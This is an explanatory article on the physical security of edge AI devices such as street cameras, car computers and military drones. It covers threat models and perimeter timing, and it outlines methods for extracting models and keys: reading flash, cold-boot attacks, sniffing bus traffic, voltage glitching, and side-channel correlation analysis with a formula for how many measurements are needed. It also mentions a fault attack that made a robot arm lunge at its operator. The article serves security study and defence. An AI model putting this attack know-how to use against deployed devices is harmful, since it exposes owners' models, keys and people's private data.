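# Physical security of edge AI devices in hostile environments

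## What is an edge AI device, and what can an attacker gain from holding one?

An edge AI device runs a trained model where its data originates, outside any data centre. Cameras, cars, robots, drones, phones and medical sensors can all be edge AI devices. Most perform inference, which means running a trained model on new data, but not training. The maker trains the model elsewhere, usually on large servers, and compresses it to fit the device. Physical security concerns attackers who can touch the device, and so can open it, measure it or disturb it while it runs.

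The usual alternative is to send the data to a cloud provider and wait for the answer. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 studies, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) list delay, bandwidth, privacy, and rules restricting the transfer of health and financial data as reasons to avoid this. They also list a smaller attack surface as a benefit, because the data need not cross a network. This holds for an attacker on the network, but nearly the opposite is true for one holding the device, who now has the model that a cloud provider would have kept in its own building.

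Edge AI devices vary enormously in memory and processor speed. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a phone with 8 GB of memory and a 3.2 GHz processor to microcontroller boards with 1 MB or less and clocks of 120 to 216 MHz. The difference matters for security because most defences use memory and computing time, and the smallest chips have little of either to spare.

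### One inference, from storage to output

A surveillance camera is probably the most familiar edge AI device. The Q1726, from the Swedish maker Axis, has 4 GB of working memory, 8 GB of flash storage and a deep learning processing unit, a circuit that Axis says runs models significantly faster than the general-purpose processor. A robot arm needs more computing power. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) controlled one with a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer board. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that investigators in Zaporizhzhia had found modules from the same Jetson Orin family in Russian drones that chose their final targets without a pilot.

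All three machines share a handful of parts:

- The system-on-chip (SoC) is one chip that holds the processor, the graphics or AI accelerator, and the memory controller.
- DRAM is the fast working memory, usually in separate packages on the same board. Its contents fade after the power goes off, though not instantly.
- The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. They lie in permanent storage (flash or a drive) when the device is off.
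- Firmware is the low-level software that starts the device and operates its hardware.
- A debug port is a set of contacts through which engineers halt the chip and inspect its memory during development. Makers ought to disable it before sale.
- A cryptographic key is a short secret number with which the device decrypts data, or signs data to prove where it came from.

When the arm's application starts, the processor copies the model's weights from the drive into DRAM, where they normally stay until the next restart. An inference begins with an image from a camera and an instruction from the operator. The accelerator then works through the model one layer at a time. For each layer, it fetches the weights from DRAM, combines them with the previous layer's output, and writes the results back to DRAM for the next layer. The last part of the model turns the result into a short sequence of motor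 commands, and the arm moves. The final output might be a label or an alarm in the camera, while in the drone it is a steering correction and, near the end of the flight, the choice of what to hit.

So the weights and intermediate results keep moving across the board between the SoC and its memory. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, distinguish attacks inside the accelerator from attacks on the memory and wires outside it. An attacker who can't reach anything inside the accelerator may still read or alter data in DRAM or on the wires to it. Some processors have memory in the same package, which makes those wires harder to reach, but a model too large to fit on the chip generally has to be stored outside it.

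### What an attacker may want

The most obvious thing an attacker can gain is the model's weights. A competitive model can take proprietary data, expensive computing and a lot of expertise to produce, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without needing any of these. Later sections explain how leakage from a running chip can reveal a model. However, Horvath and colleagues point out that anyone can run an openly published model on their own hardware, so attacking a device that carries one makes sense only if the model controls something the device does.

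Lee and colleagues contrast the 128 or 256 bits of a typical cryptographic key with the far larger set of weights in a neural network. If the maker has encrypted the weights in storage, extracting the key is a quicker way to get them. Keys can also protect a device's output. Axis gives each of its cameras a unique key for signing video, so that viewers can check that nobody has altered the footage since it left the camera. An attacker who extracted that key could sign forged footage as if it came from that camera.

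Then there is the private data that the device takes in: faces, voices, heartbeats. How much of it a thief gets depends on how long the device keeps it. In Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025), the maker of street sensors for hundreds of US communities stated that its gunshot detector can hold no more than 50 seconds of audio. The drones in Zaporizhzhia held a good deal more. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the Nvidia module was unencrypted, and that they could view the terrain images it used for navigation and work out from its code which types of target it was trained to recognise, propane tanks among them. (In the technical sense the Ukrainians were the attackers here. The word implies nothing about who is in the right.)

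An attacker may also want to control what the device does. Horvath and colleagues made their robot arm lunge at its operator by disturbing the chip that ran the model.

The last asset is knowledge that the attacker can use against other devices. It is easy to overlook because it does no harm to the device in hand. Makers commonly ship the same model in every unit, so an attacker who has extracted it from one knows the architecture, weights and defences of all the rest. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker can then compute adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that make a model misread them, and use them on units that nobody has touched. The study concerns models inside phone apps, but its argument does not depend on the device being a phone. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026),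 a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, adds that extracted firmware and communication protocols help in the same way. Its main concern is a fleet whose models go wrong subtly, and only under conditions the attacker has chosen, rather than one that stops working.

Security engineers sort harms like these under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret, and it fails when someone copies the camera's weights or listens to its recordings. Integrity means data and computations are what they should be. The lunging arm and forged footage with a genuine signature are both failures of integrity. Availability means the device works when somebody needs it, and it fails when a thief takes a camera or an attacker drains a sensor's battery. Lee and colleagues mention self-driving cars, where a late decision can injure someone.

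One attack can fall under several of these headings, and the standard ratings do not capture this well. Huckelberry and colleagues scored attacks on very small devices with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale from 0 to 10. They rated reading out the memory as a loss of confidentiality only. They rated fault injection, which means deliberately disturbing a running chip so that it computes wrongly, as a loss of integrity and availability but not confidentiality. Yet Horvath and colleagues note that attackers also use faults to infer secret data. All four hardware attacks on the list scored as medium, between 4.2 and 6.1. These scores probably understate the danger to a fleet, because the scale lowers the score of any attack that needs physical access and does not account for what a thief can learn from one device about ten thousand identical ones.

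### How deep an attack goes

Many physical attacks never touch the inside of the chip. A side channel is information that leaks through a device's power use, electromagnetic emission, timing, heat or light. It exists because a circuit draws slightly different currents for different data, a property of the hardware that a software update cannot remove. In fault injection, the attacker instead disturbs the device through its supply voltage or clock signal, or with an electromagnetic pulse or a laser.

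Specialists classify attacks by how much of the chip they damage or expose. A non-invasive attack leaves the chip's package closed. A semi-invasive attack opens the package and exposes the silicon, but makes no electrical contact with the internal wiring. An invasive attack makes that contact or strips the chip down. Lee and colleagues give two examples of invasive attacks: microprobing, which reads values directly from internal memory or wires, and removing the chip's layers one by one under a microscope, which researchers have used to recover an entire design.

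Papers differ on which attacks count as non-invasive. *PermuteV* (2025), a processor design meant to resist side-channel attacks, classes electromagnetic measurement as non-invasive because the instrument only has to be near the device, whereas power analysis and voltage glitching require changes to the hardware. Under the usual definition those two are also non-invasive, since cutting a trace on the circuit board leaves the chip intact. Horvath and colleagues call their own attack non-invasive although it starts with removing the heatsink or the enclosure. A non-invasive attack therefore leaves the chip intact but may still involve opening the enclosure. A sensor on the lid may well detect such an attack, and the device can look untouched once someone puts the lid back on.

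### Four attacker profiles

Whether a device is secure depends on who is attacking it. Oesch and colleagues define four attacker profiles, ordered roughly by the access they require. The street-camera examples below are illustrations.

| Profile | What the attacker has | On a street camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query access | A choice of inputs, and a view of the outputs that the device exposes by design | Holding printed patterns up to the lens and watching for alarms |
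| Software control | Control of an application, driver or operating system outside the protected part of the processor | Running a program on the camera after breaking in over the network |
| Device capture | The device itself: its storage, debug ports, power use and emissions, plus limited fault injection | Taking the camera down and connecting it to instruments |
| Laboratory access | All that capture gives, plus the means to open the chip and probe inside it | Handing the SoC to a chip-analysis laboratory |

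A higher level of access in the table does not necessarily include the lower ones, as Oesch and colleagues warn. Some fault attacks need only software. In two older cases, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, researchers used a processor's own power-management controls to make it miscalculate, with nobody near the machine. Attackers can also exploit side channels remotely, and Lee and colleagues cite an attack that read a chip's power use through a software interface built for power monitoring. Nor does possessing a device give an attacker control of its software. Horvath and colleagues assume an attacker who has the device on a bench with its cover off, but who has no software privileges and can reach the model only through its normal input. A maker who has dealt with device capture may therefore still need to protect against attackers who control the software.

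Even with a profile attached, the claim "secure against device capture" cannot yet be tested. Oesch and colleagues want it to state how many queries or side-channel measurements the attacker can make, how much time and equipment they have, and how many devices they have captured. A design that resists an attack using ten thousand measurements may fail against one using ten million. The number of devices also matters, because an attacker with ten identical cameras can ruin nine while learning how to open the tenth.

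The capture scenario in their paper also assumes an honest maker. Oesch and colleagues treat stolen signing keys and supply-chain tampering as problems separate from capture. Lee and colleagues also put hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits inserted into a chip during design or manufacture, in a separate category.

### What makes an environment hostile

For an edge device, a hostile environment is any place where an attacker can get hold of it and work on it undisturbed. A battlefield is the clearest example. According to Kramer, some of the AI-guided drones tested by Russia failed to explode and came down intact, and the people who found them had state support. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) reported another Jetson Orin module in a cruise missile and announced the publication of data on 35 electronic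 components from Russian weapons. A designer of military equipment has to assume that attackers will be able to study it in a laboratory from the day it is first used.

An unattended pole is a milder case. Flock Safety disclosed in its 2025 alert that its plate readers and gunshot detectors had an enabled debug interface, hardcoded credentials and program code stored as clear text. For the debug interface, the public record is MITRE's *CVE-2025-47822* (2025), which lists improper access control as the flaw. The company called both the severity and the likelihood of exploitation low, since an attacker would need physical access to a camera that typically hangs several feet above normal height. (A brochure from Flock Safety assigns the reading of the plates to cloud software, so these cameras are an example of exposure on a pole and not of inference on one.)

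An attacker's workbench is an equally hostile environment, and an attacker can get a device there without taking one down from its mount. For *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem*, Gaines (2025) bought sensors of this kind, and the AI compute boxes that support them, on second-hand marketplaces. He found 45 vulnerabilities, 22 of which have received entries in the public catalogue. Flock Safety (2025) replied that exploiting them would take physical access and "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware". That is a fair answer to concerns about attacks over the internet, but a weak one to concerns about physical attacks, because Gaines got access by buying the devices and learned about the hardware by examining them.

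The attacker may also be the device's owner. Horvath and colleagues include in their threat model a device holder who wants to bypass the safeguards of its AI model, and the phone users Zhang and colleagues consider need only unpack an app they installed themselves. Such owners have the device lawfully, can work on it at home for as long as it takes, and can buy another if it breaks.

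## Why can edge devices not rely on guards, locks and firewalls?

Guards, locks and firewalls are forms of perimeter security, which protects a machine by controlling who can reach it. Much of computer security implicitly depends on a perimeter. A bank's server may have almost no defence against someone with a screwdriver, but this rarely matters because the building keeps such people out. Engineers who protect places like nuclear sites have worked out the conditions a perimeter must meet to succeed, and a camera on a pole does not come close to meeting them.

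### A race between delay and response

Walls and locks don't stop a determined intruder for good; they buy time. *Access Delay*, a chapter of the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, explains that an owner usually cannot keep enough guards to station some at every asset, so barriers have to hold an intruder up until a response force arrives. Training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, give the condition for success: detection and response together must take less time than the intruder's task. In symbols:

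T_delay > T_detect + T_respond

Here T_delay is the time the intruder still needs after setting off the first sensor, T_detect is the time it takes someone to receive the alarm and confirm it is real, and T_respond is the time the guards need to get there. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* calculates delay by adding the time to break each barrier to the time spent moving between barriers, starting from the first point of detection. A steel door that an intruder cuts through before any alarm goes off therefore adds nothing to T_delay.

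Suppose a data hall has an alarm on its outer door (all the numbers here are invented). A thief needs 3 minutes for that door, 1 for the corridor, 4 for the hall door, 2 for the cage around the rack, 2 to remove a server and 3 to get out, or 15 minutes in total. Staff confirm the alarm in 1 minute and guards arrive 4 minutes later, 10 minutes before the thief could have left.

Training material from Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses the same calculation, working backwards from the thief's escape, to find the critical detection point, the last moment at which an alarm is still useful. In the data hall, the guards need 5 minutes in all to respond, and the thief needs 5 minutes to remove the server and leave. If the only sensor were on the server itself, the guards and the thief would reach the exit at the same time.

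| Place | Delay after the first alarm | Detection | Response | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data hall | 15 min | 1 min | 4 min | Guards have 10 minutes to spare |
| Camera on a pole | 3 min | 1 min | 10 min | Police arrive 8 minutes late |
| Captured drone | Any length | Any length | Never | The attacker always finishes |

The row for the camera is optimistic because it assumes that someone responds to an alarm at once. In Winona, Minnesota, thieves took all eight of the city's Flock cameras in the summer of 2026, cutting the poles near the base. MPR News (2026) reported that police discovered the thefts on the evening of 1 August, when an officer noticed that the cameras had shown no recent activity. According to FOX 9's *8 Flock cameras stolen in Winona, police still haven't located cameras* (2026), the thefts took place between 29 July and 1 August, so detection may have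 taken up to three days.

A maker could improve these numbers with a tilt alarm and a thicker pole, but the condition also requires somebody to reach any pole within minutes, at any hour. SimeonOnSecurity's *50+ Critical Security Vulnerabilities Expose Nation's Largest Private Surveillance Network* reports more than 80,000 Flock cameras in the United States, and KROC-AM News reports that each Winona camera and its pole are worth $3,000. Nobody is going to pay for a guard post to protect equipment of that value. Police in Oviedo, Florida, tried deterrence instead, putting up a decoy after thefts in July and August 2026. 404 Media's *Man Charged With 3 Felonies for Breaking 3D Printed Decoy Flock Camera* (2026) describes the arrest that followed. An arrest may discourage the next thief, but it doesn't protect the data on a camera that has already been stolen.

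For the drone, T_respond is infinite. Its owner may know to the metre where it came down but have no way to send anyone. No casing is thick enough to satisfy the condition, and any response has to come from the device itself.

A firewall cannot stop someone from reading a memory chip on a bench either, because doing so sends no network traffic for it to filter. The device also usually holds the credentials that let it through its owner's firewall, so anyone who extracts them can connect as the device. The car computer and the street camera described below both held such credentials.

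### What the timing condition leaves out

Locks and other barriers are meant to delay an intruder until guards arrive, which assumes that the intruder has to finish the attack on the premises. Someone who steals a camera only has to take it away. They can then spend months at home reading out its storage, finding the debug port and learning how the chip starts. Barriers inside the device still slow this work down, but no guards are coming to interrupt it.

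Attackers can also practise on a second-hand unit of the same product. Sandia's slides list three benefits of putting several barriers in a row: the intruder is less certain about the system, has to prepare more, and has more points at which to fail. These benefits are small against an attacker who can buy such a unit, because studying it removes the uncertainty, and a failed attempt on it ruins one circuit board and sets off no alarm.

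The attacker may also be the device's lawful owner, in which case a guard has no intrusion to detect or interrupt.

### Devices that people have bought, captured and opened

Tesla's driver-assistance computers provide two well-documented cases. In the first, three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin bought a circuit board from a scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. The board's main chip used secure boot, which runs each stage of start-up only if its digital signature is valid. A dedicated security system on the chip verified the signatures of all later software, according to Keysight (2024), a maker of test equipment. The students bypassed secure boot with voltage glitching, which injects faults through the power supply.

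The students presented their results on 27 December 2023. According to their abstract, the Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), they gained full administrator control and extracted program code, user data and several cryptographic keys from the board. Autopilot used one of those keys, which was unique to the unit, to identify itself to Tesla's servers. SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* adds that they recovered a video, with GPS coordinates, that the car's previous owner had deleted. The abstract doesn't list the driving models, but it is reasonable to infer that the students extracted those too, since the platform's security was what kept the models from competitors. SoS-VO also repeats the claim that every Tesla model is vulnerable, which is an extrapolation from the hardware the students had.

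The other Tesla computer came from a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the highway patrol kept the Autopilot unit for years while the victims' lawyers tried to get its data from the company. In October 2024, under terms agreed with Tesla, a hacker working for the lawyers opened a forensic copy of the unit's data on a laptop in a Starbucks. Within minutes he found the crucial records, which the car had marked for deletion moments after the crash.

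The video the hacker made from the data showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Tesla's lawyer said these detections proved that an attentive driver could have reacted, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said they proved that the car had failed to warn the driver. The jury found Tesla 33 percent liable. The case matters for physical security because the data survived five years in storage and was then extracted in minutes. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he couldn't do the same with a car that crashed today, so the case is weak evidence about Tesla's current hardware.

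According to SimeonOnSecurity, which relies on reporting by WIRED, 404 Media and the security researcher Micah Lee, a collective unscrewed a Flock street camera that was in service in September 2026, copied its storage, and gave the copy to a group that published it. The images and logs were encrypted, but the key was stored on the same partition. The application code in the storage also contained a key for Flock's own servers.

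The published copy included an 18 GB partition containing imagery, although Flock Safety had earlier said that someone who reached a camera on its pole would get no footage because the device keeps data only very briefly after sending it to the cloud. That statement is quoted in *Federal Insecurity*, by the campaign site Have I Been Flocked. The company said it had received no report of the new claims through its disclosure process and had too little detail to assess them. It also said that removing the camera was illegal, which SimeonOnSecurity accepts, but any punishment would come after the copy was already public.

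Russian drones recovered in Ukraine are the largest group of captured AI devices on public record. They are also the group in which findings are hardest to tell from guesses, though some findings are clear. Khrystoforov (2025) reports in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* that specialists dismantled a Shahed of the new MS series, shot down over Sumy Oblast in June 2025, and found an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin computer. Jamming can also bring a drone down nearly intact. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a drone with automatic final guidance that came down in the Kherson region before it had locked on to a target. The commander of a Ukrainian unit then published an analysis of it on YouTube.

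Claims that these drones operate without a pilot often rest on missing parts. Bondar (2026), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Bondar cited intercepted examples that lacked the radio equipment an operator would need, carried enough computing power for AI, and behaved in the air as if they chose their own targets. Yet Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports a V2U with a mobile-network modem, a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, and a mode for remote piloting. The two accounts may concern different versions. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* similarly infers that a smaller drone, the Molniya, is autonomous from a wreck that contained a camera and a computer but no control antenna.

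A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering by radio, but it shows very little about what the software was doing. The contents of the memory are much better evidence, and the Ukrainian officials whom Kramer interviewed could read them only because the module was unencrypted. The lack of encryption would also have helped anyone who wanted to copy the model.

Capturing a device can also help an adversary cut off the supply of its parts, even if its data is encrypted. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026), Ukraine's military intelligence published its findings on the cruise missile with the Jetson module to help its partners identify the foreign technology inside and block the supply.

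### What the second device costs

If attackers can always get hold of some devices, the cost of opening one matters less than the cost of opening the next. Suppose the first break costs F, and every further device costs c. An attacker who opens n devices then pays

F + (n − 1) × c

To use invented figures again, let F be $100,000, most of it wages for months of work. If all devices share one secret, such as a decryption key, the attacker can use it on the next unit with a few minutes of labour, so let c be $10. If every device has its own secret, the attacker knows the method but must repeat it on each unit, with instruments and a skilled person, so let c be $2,000.

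| Devices opened | One shared secret | A separate secret in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 | $100,990 (about $1,010 each) | $298,000 (about $2,980 each) |
| 10,000 | $199,990 (about $20 each) | $20,098,000 (about $2,010 each) |

If the contents of each device are worth $500 to the attacker, an attack on devices that share a secret breaks even at the 205th device and earns about $4.8 million over 10,000. With separate secrets, the attack never makes a profit, because each additional device costs four times what it brings in, even though the first device is no harder to break.

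The real cases differ in the same way. The Berlin students' key was unique to one Autopilot unit, so an attacker would have to repeat the glitching on the next car. A server key written into Flock's application code is presumably identical in every camera running the same software. Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data* puts the cost of the students' tool at €600, but F also includes the time of three doctoral researchers. Most of that time went into finding a method, which can be reused on other units even if their keys differ.

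Separate secrets add no protection for the weights if every unit carries the same model, because only the top row of the table applies to a thief who wants to copy them. An owner whose model is worth $5 million to a competitor therefore has to raise F itself or make a copied model useless elsewhere. Oesch and colleagues warn that giving each device a different model cannot make up for a shared key or a bug in firmware that all devices run.

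### Chips sold for a guarded room

Some chip makers assume that their customers keep the chips inside a secure perimeter. AMD made this assumption unusually clear in two 2026 bulletins about its 7-series FPGAs, chips whose circuitry the customer defines by loading a configuration file called the bitstream. An FPGA can implement a neural network directly in hardware. The bitstream then holds the design and sometimes the weights, so makers encrypt it.

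In February, AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) acknowledged that academic researchers had recovered decrypted configuration data by optical measurement through the back of the chip. AMD responded that such an attack lies outside the threat model for these parts, and that customers should keep systems physically secure and closed. In September, after an outside researcher had read configuration data at a different point in the chip, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) told customers to "treat physical possession of the device as out-of-scope for bitstream-confidentiality guarantees". Where the risk of physical attack is high, AMD suggests that customers consider enclosures that reveal or react to tampering, and coatings that make the silicon harder to reach.

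AMD's reason is fair up to a point. The attack requires unrestricted access to the back of the die and the sort of equipment chip makers use to analyse failed parts. A thief who saws down a pole has neither, and chips could not stay cheap if makers had to defend every one against laboratory attacks. AMD could also have cited the age of the 7-series, which dates from around 2010, but did not. An explicit exclusion serves customers better than a vague promise of security.

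Still, the cost of equipment is part of F, which an attacker can spread over a whole fleet, so it protects a hobbyist's project much better than a product with ten thousand identical units. Oesch and colleagues cite an earlier attack on these chips, Starbleed, which in 2020 broke the confidentiality and authenticity of 7-series bitstreams through the configuration interface alone, without optical equipment. Designs can avoid that weakness by decrypting in the customer's own part of the circuit, and the September bulletin covers designs of this kind.

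This leaves the problem to whoever builds the device. A company can easily follow AMD's advice if it puts such a chip in a data centre, but it can't keep a roadside camera physically secure in any ordinary sense, so it has to build physical protection into the camera's enclosure or choose another chip.

### Are remote attacks the bigger problem?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object to spending money on physical protection, since an attacker on the network can reach every device at once without leaving home. There is good evidence for this objection. According to Oesch and colleagues, hackers gained access in 2021 to 150,000 live customer cameras from Verkada, which had neglected basics such as strong passwords. The Winona thieves, by comparison, took eight cameras. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI Powered Cameras to the Internet* describes how reporters watched live video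 from Flock cameras and followed a man on rollerblades from one camera to the next without touching any of them.

Most physical damage is not espionage. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) cites a review by the US broadcaster NPR that found vandalism in at least 36 states. People had sawn cameras down, driven into them, shot them and covered them in paint, and probably few of them were trying to get the firmware.

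A maker with default passwords and unpatched software should fix those before it buys a tamper sensor. Beyond setting that priority, comparing how often physical and network attacks happen is less useful than it looks. Nobody seems to have published incident counts comparing the two, and the counts would be skewed anyway, because vandalism leaves visible damage and a network intrusion may leave logs, but someone who buys a camera online and copies its model at home leaves no trace that the maker could count.

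Physical attacks can also lead to remote ones. Flock Safety's reply to Gaines rested on the need for physical access. But SimeonOnSecurity, drawing partly on what he found in bought devices, lists four flaws in Flock devices that the public catalogue rates as exploitable over a network, with severity scores of 7.5 or higher. An attacker can open one unit to discover a remote attack that works on all the others, and an incident report would then record only the remote attack.

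A maker can often repair a flaw in network software after the sale by sending out an update, but a chip that leaks secrets through its power supply, or a key fixed in its circuitry, stays the same until someone replaces the hardware. The maker therefore has to decide on physical protection before it knows whether anyone will attack. For a cheap sensor that runs a public model and holds no shared secret, the money is probably better spent on software. The argument for spending it on software is much weaker for a fleet whose units all share one key or one valuable model, and it hardly applies to a drone with no radio link, because attackers get in mainly by capturing it.

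## How can someone holding a device copy its model or read its data?

Attackers generally use the easiest method that works. They don't need to measure a chip's magnetic field if the weights are stored unencrypted in flash. Published attacks range from copying a file to recording millions of inferences with laboratory instruments. The harder attacks matter mainly for devices whose makers have already blocked the easier ones.

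### Files, debug ports and cold memory

Flash chips are standard parts with published interfaces. An attacker can read one with an inexpensive adapter, or plug a removable drive into a laptop. The model is often stored as a file in a public framework's format, such as Google's TensorFlow Lite, that holds both its structure and its weights. The copy is exact, and copying a model with a billion weights is hardly more work than copying one with a thousand. Encrypting the storage prevents this unless the key is stored alongside the data, as it was in the Flock camera.

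A device normally has to decrypt its weights before it can use them, so DRAM holds a readable copy unless the processor also encrypts its memory. An attacker can read that copy through an enabled debug port without the key.

If the port is closed, an attacker may still be able to read the memory chips, because DRAM loses its data more slowly when it is cold. In a cold-boot attack, the attacker chills the memory, cuts the power and reads what remains. *AI Attacks AI* (Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay) describes one that Won and colleagues carried out on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, which was passing a model to an Intel accelerator. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) notes that this attack recovered the weights but not the type of each layer, which left many possible architectures to try.

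### Listening between chips

The same family of Intel accelerators provides the clearest case of a model stolen in transit. The Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB stick with a chip that runs neural networks for small computers, which send it the model over USB. For the master's thesis *Side-Channel Attacks against Neural Network Hardware Accelerators* (University of Lübeck, 2021), Treff placed a USB recorder between the computer and the stick and worked out the format of the data, which had a header, a description of the inputs and outputs, a list of processing stages, and a block of weights.

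Treff rebuilt the complete model from one such transfer, in the format of Intel's software. In the evaluation, the copy classified only one input differently from the original. The attack needed no statistical analysis or expensive equipment because the designers had connected the accelerator through an unencrypted cable.

Any device with a separate accelerator or memory has a similar weakness, although tapping fine wires on a circuit board is harder than unplugging a USB stick. Encrypting the traffic hides the values but not necessarily the pattern of reads and writes. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Hua and colleagues, who recovered a network's structure from its memory access pattern alone. Hua's team observed that pattern through a malicious circuit planted in the design, which most thieves could not do.

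### Why a computation leaks

Even if the maker has encrypted the storage and memory traffic and disabled the debug port, the chip still has to do arithmetic with the weights. It represents each bit as a voltage on a wire, and changing that voltage takes a small burst of current, while leaving it alone takes almost none. A register (a storage cell inside the processor) that goes from 0000 to 0111 flips three bits and draws more current than one that goes from 0000 to 0001. The changing current also produces a changing magnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up.

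Engineers call the number of flipped bits the Hamming distance. A simpler model of leakage uses the Hamming weight, the number of ones in a value. Both models approximate a real chip's power use well enough for an attack.

A trace is a recording of a chip's power use or emissions during one inference. Large features of the model are visible in a single trace because different kinds of layer keep the chip busy in different ways and for different lengths of time. Treff reconstructed the structure of a model on the Intel stick from one inference. *Extracting Machine Learning Models from IoT ML Accelerators*, a poster by Treff, Tiemann and colleagues, gives the price of the oscilloscope as under $500 and lists the recovery of weights as unfinished. A single weight's effect on one trace is too small to see, so attackers need to analyze many traces statistically to recover weights.

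### Guess, predict, compare

Correlation analysis recovers a secret value by testing guesses. The attacker runs the device on many known inputs and records a trace for each. For every possible value of the secret, they calculate what the chip would have computed and how many bits would have flipped. The guess whose predictions best match the traces is probably right.

In a simplified example with invented measurements, a chip multiplies a secret weight by a known input and stores the product in a register that held zero. The number of bits that flip therefore equals the number of ones in the product.

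| Known input | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Correlation with measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured leakage | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | |
| Prediction if the weight is 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.98 |
| Prediction if the weight is 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −0.13 |
| Prediction if the weight is 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.98 |

The measurements rule out 5 but can't distinguish 3 from 6, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. Attackers can tell 3 from 6 by targeting the running sum to which the chip adds each product. Neural networks pose a similar difficulty more generally, because many wrong guesses predict nearly the same leakage as the right one.

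On a real chip the correlation is much lower, because thousands of other circuits are switching at the same moment. The standard textbook, *Power Analysis Attacks* by Mangard, Oswald and Popp, estimates the number of measurements an attacker needs as

N = 3 + 8 × (z / ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)))²

Here r is the correlation that the correct guess achieves, and z sets the confidence the attacker requires. A z of 3.72 corresponds to 99.99 percent confidence that the correct guess can be distinguished from one with no correlation. If r is 0.1, the logarithm is about 0.2007. Dividing 3.72 by this gives 18.5, and squaring, multiplying by 8 and adding 3 gives about 2,750 measurements. If r is 0.01, the attacker needs about 277,000.

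For a small correlation r, the number of measurements an attacker needs, N, is roughly 28/r². A defence that halves the correlation therefore quadruples the measurements needed, and one that cuts it to a tenth multiplies them by a hundred. That hundredfold increase would extend an attack that takes ten days of recording to nearly three years.

Designers use some defences that reduce leakage without removing it, such as masking, which mixes random numbers into the arithmetic. Dubey and Aysu (2025), in *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI*, trained models with interchangeable configurations that the device switches between at random during inference. With this switching, evidence of leakage on Google's Edge TPU built up more slowly over 20,000 traces.

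### What TPUXtract recovered

The Edge TPU is a small accelerator that Google has used in its Pixel phones and Coral boards. Its internal design is secret, which made it a good test of whether an attacker needs to know how a chip works. Kurian and colleagues tried to recover the hyperparameters of a model running on the chip. These are the settings that define each layer, such as its type, the number and size of its filters, and its activation function.

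They counted 5,528 possible configurations for a single layer. Earlier attacks on accelerators used a classifier trained in advance to recognise layers from their traces. Gupta and colleagues recovered settings this way with more than 95 percent accuracy from NVDLA, an open Nvidia accelerator design. Covering every possibility with this approach is impractical because a layer's trace also depends on the size of the data it receives from earlier layers. Two layers already give about 25 million combinations.

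TPUXtract works through the model one layer at a time. The researchers recorded the target's electromagnetic emission, then ran every candidate for the first layer on the chip and looked for the one whose emission best matched the recording. They fixed that layer and did the same for the next. Each layer takes about three hours, so the smallest of their 18 test models, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and the largest, with 242, would take a month.

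The attack made no errors on 14 of the 18 models and averaged 99.91 percent accuracy. Its mistakes were small. In one model, for example, it estimated 963 nodes for a layer that had 965.

The 99.91 percent is the accuracy of the extracted layer settings, though some press accounts have presented it as the accuracy of a stolen model. Kurian and colleagues state that their attack does not target the weights, and a thief who has only the settings has an untrained network that can't recognise anything. The settings are still useful because a thief needs them to recover the weights by correlation analysis.

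Kurian and colleagues also assume that the attacker can load their own models onto the device and set the weights of chosen layers in the target model to zero. They further assume that the attacker correctly guesses the connections wherever a layer joins the outputs of two earlier ones. Anyone with that much control over an ordinary development board could probably copy the model file from its storage instead. The attack is more relevant to a product whose maker has encrypted the model but still allows the device to run other people's models.

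### How far weight recovery has got

A review by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all published attacks on weights had targeted microcontrollers or FPGAs. Microcontrollers are the easiest targets because they carry out one operation after another. In every attack on weights, the attacker had to know the model's architecture first. Under the review's general threat model, the attacker has an identical device to practise on and the target has no countermeasures.

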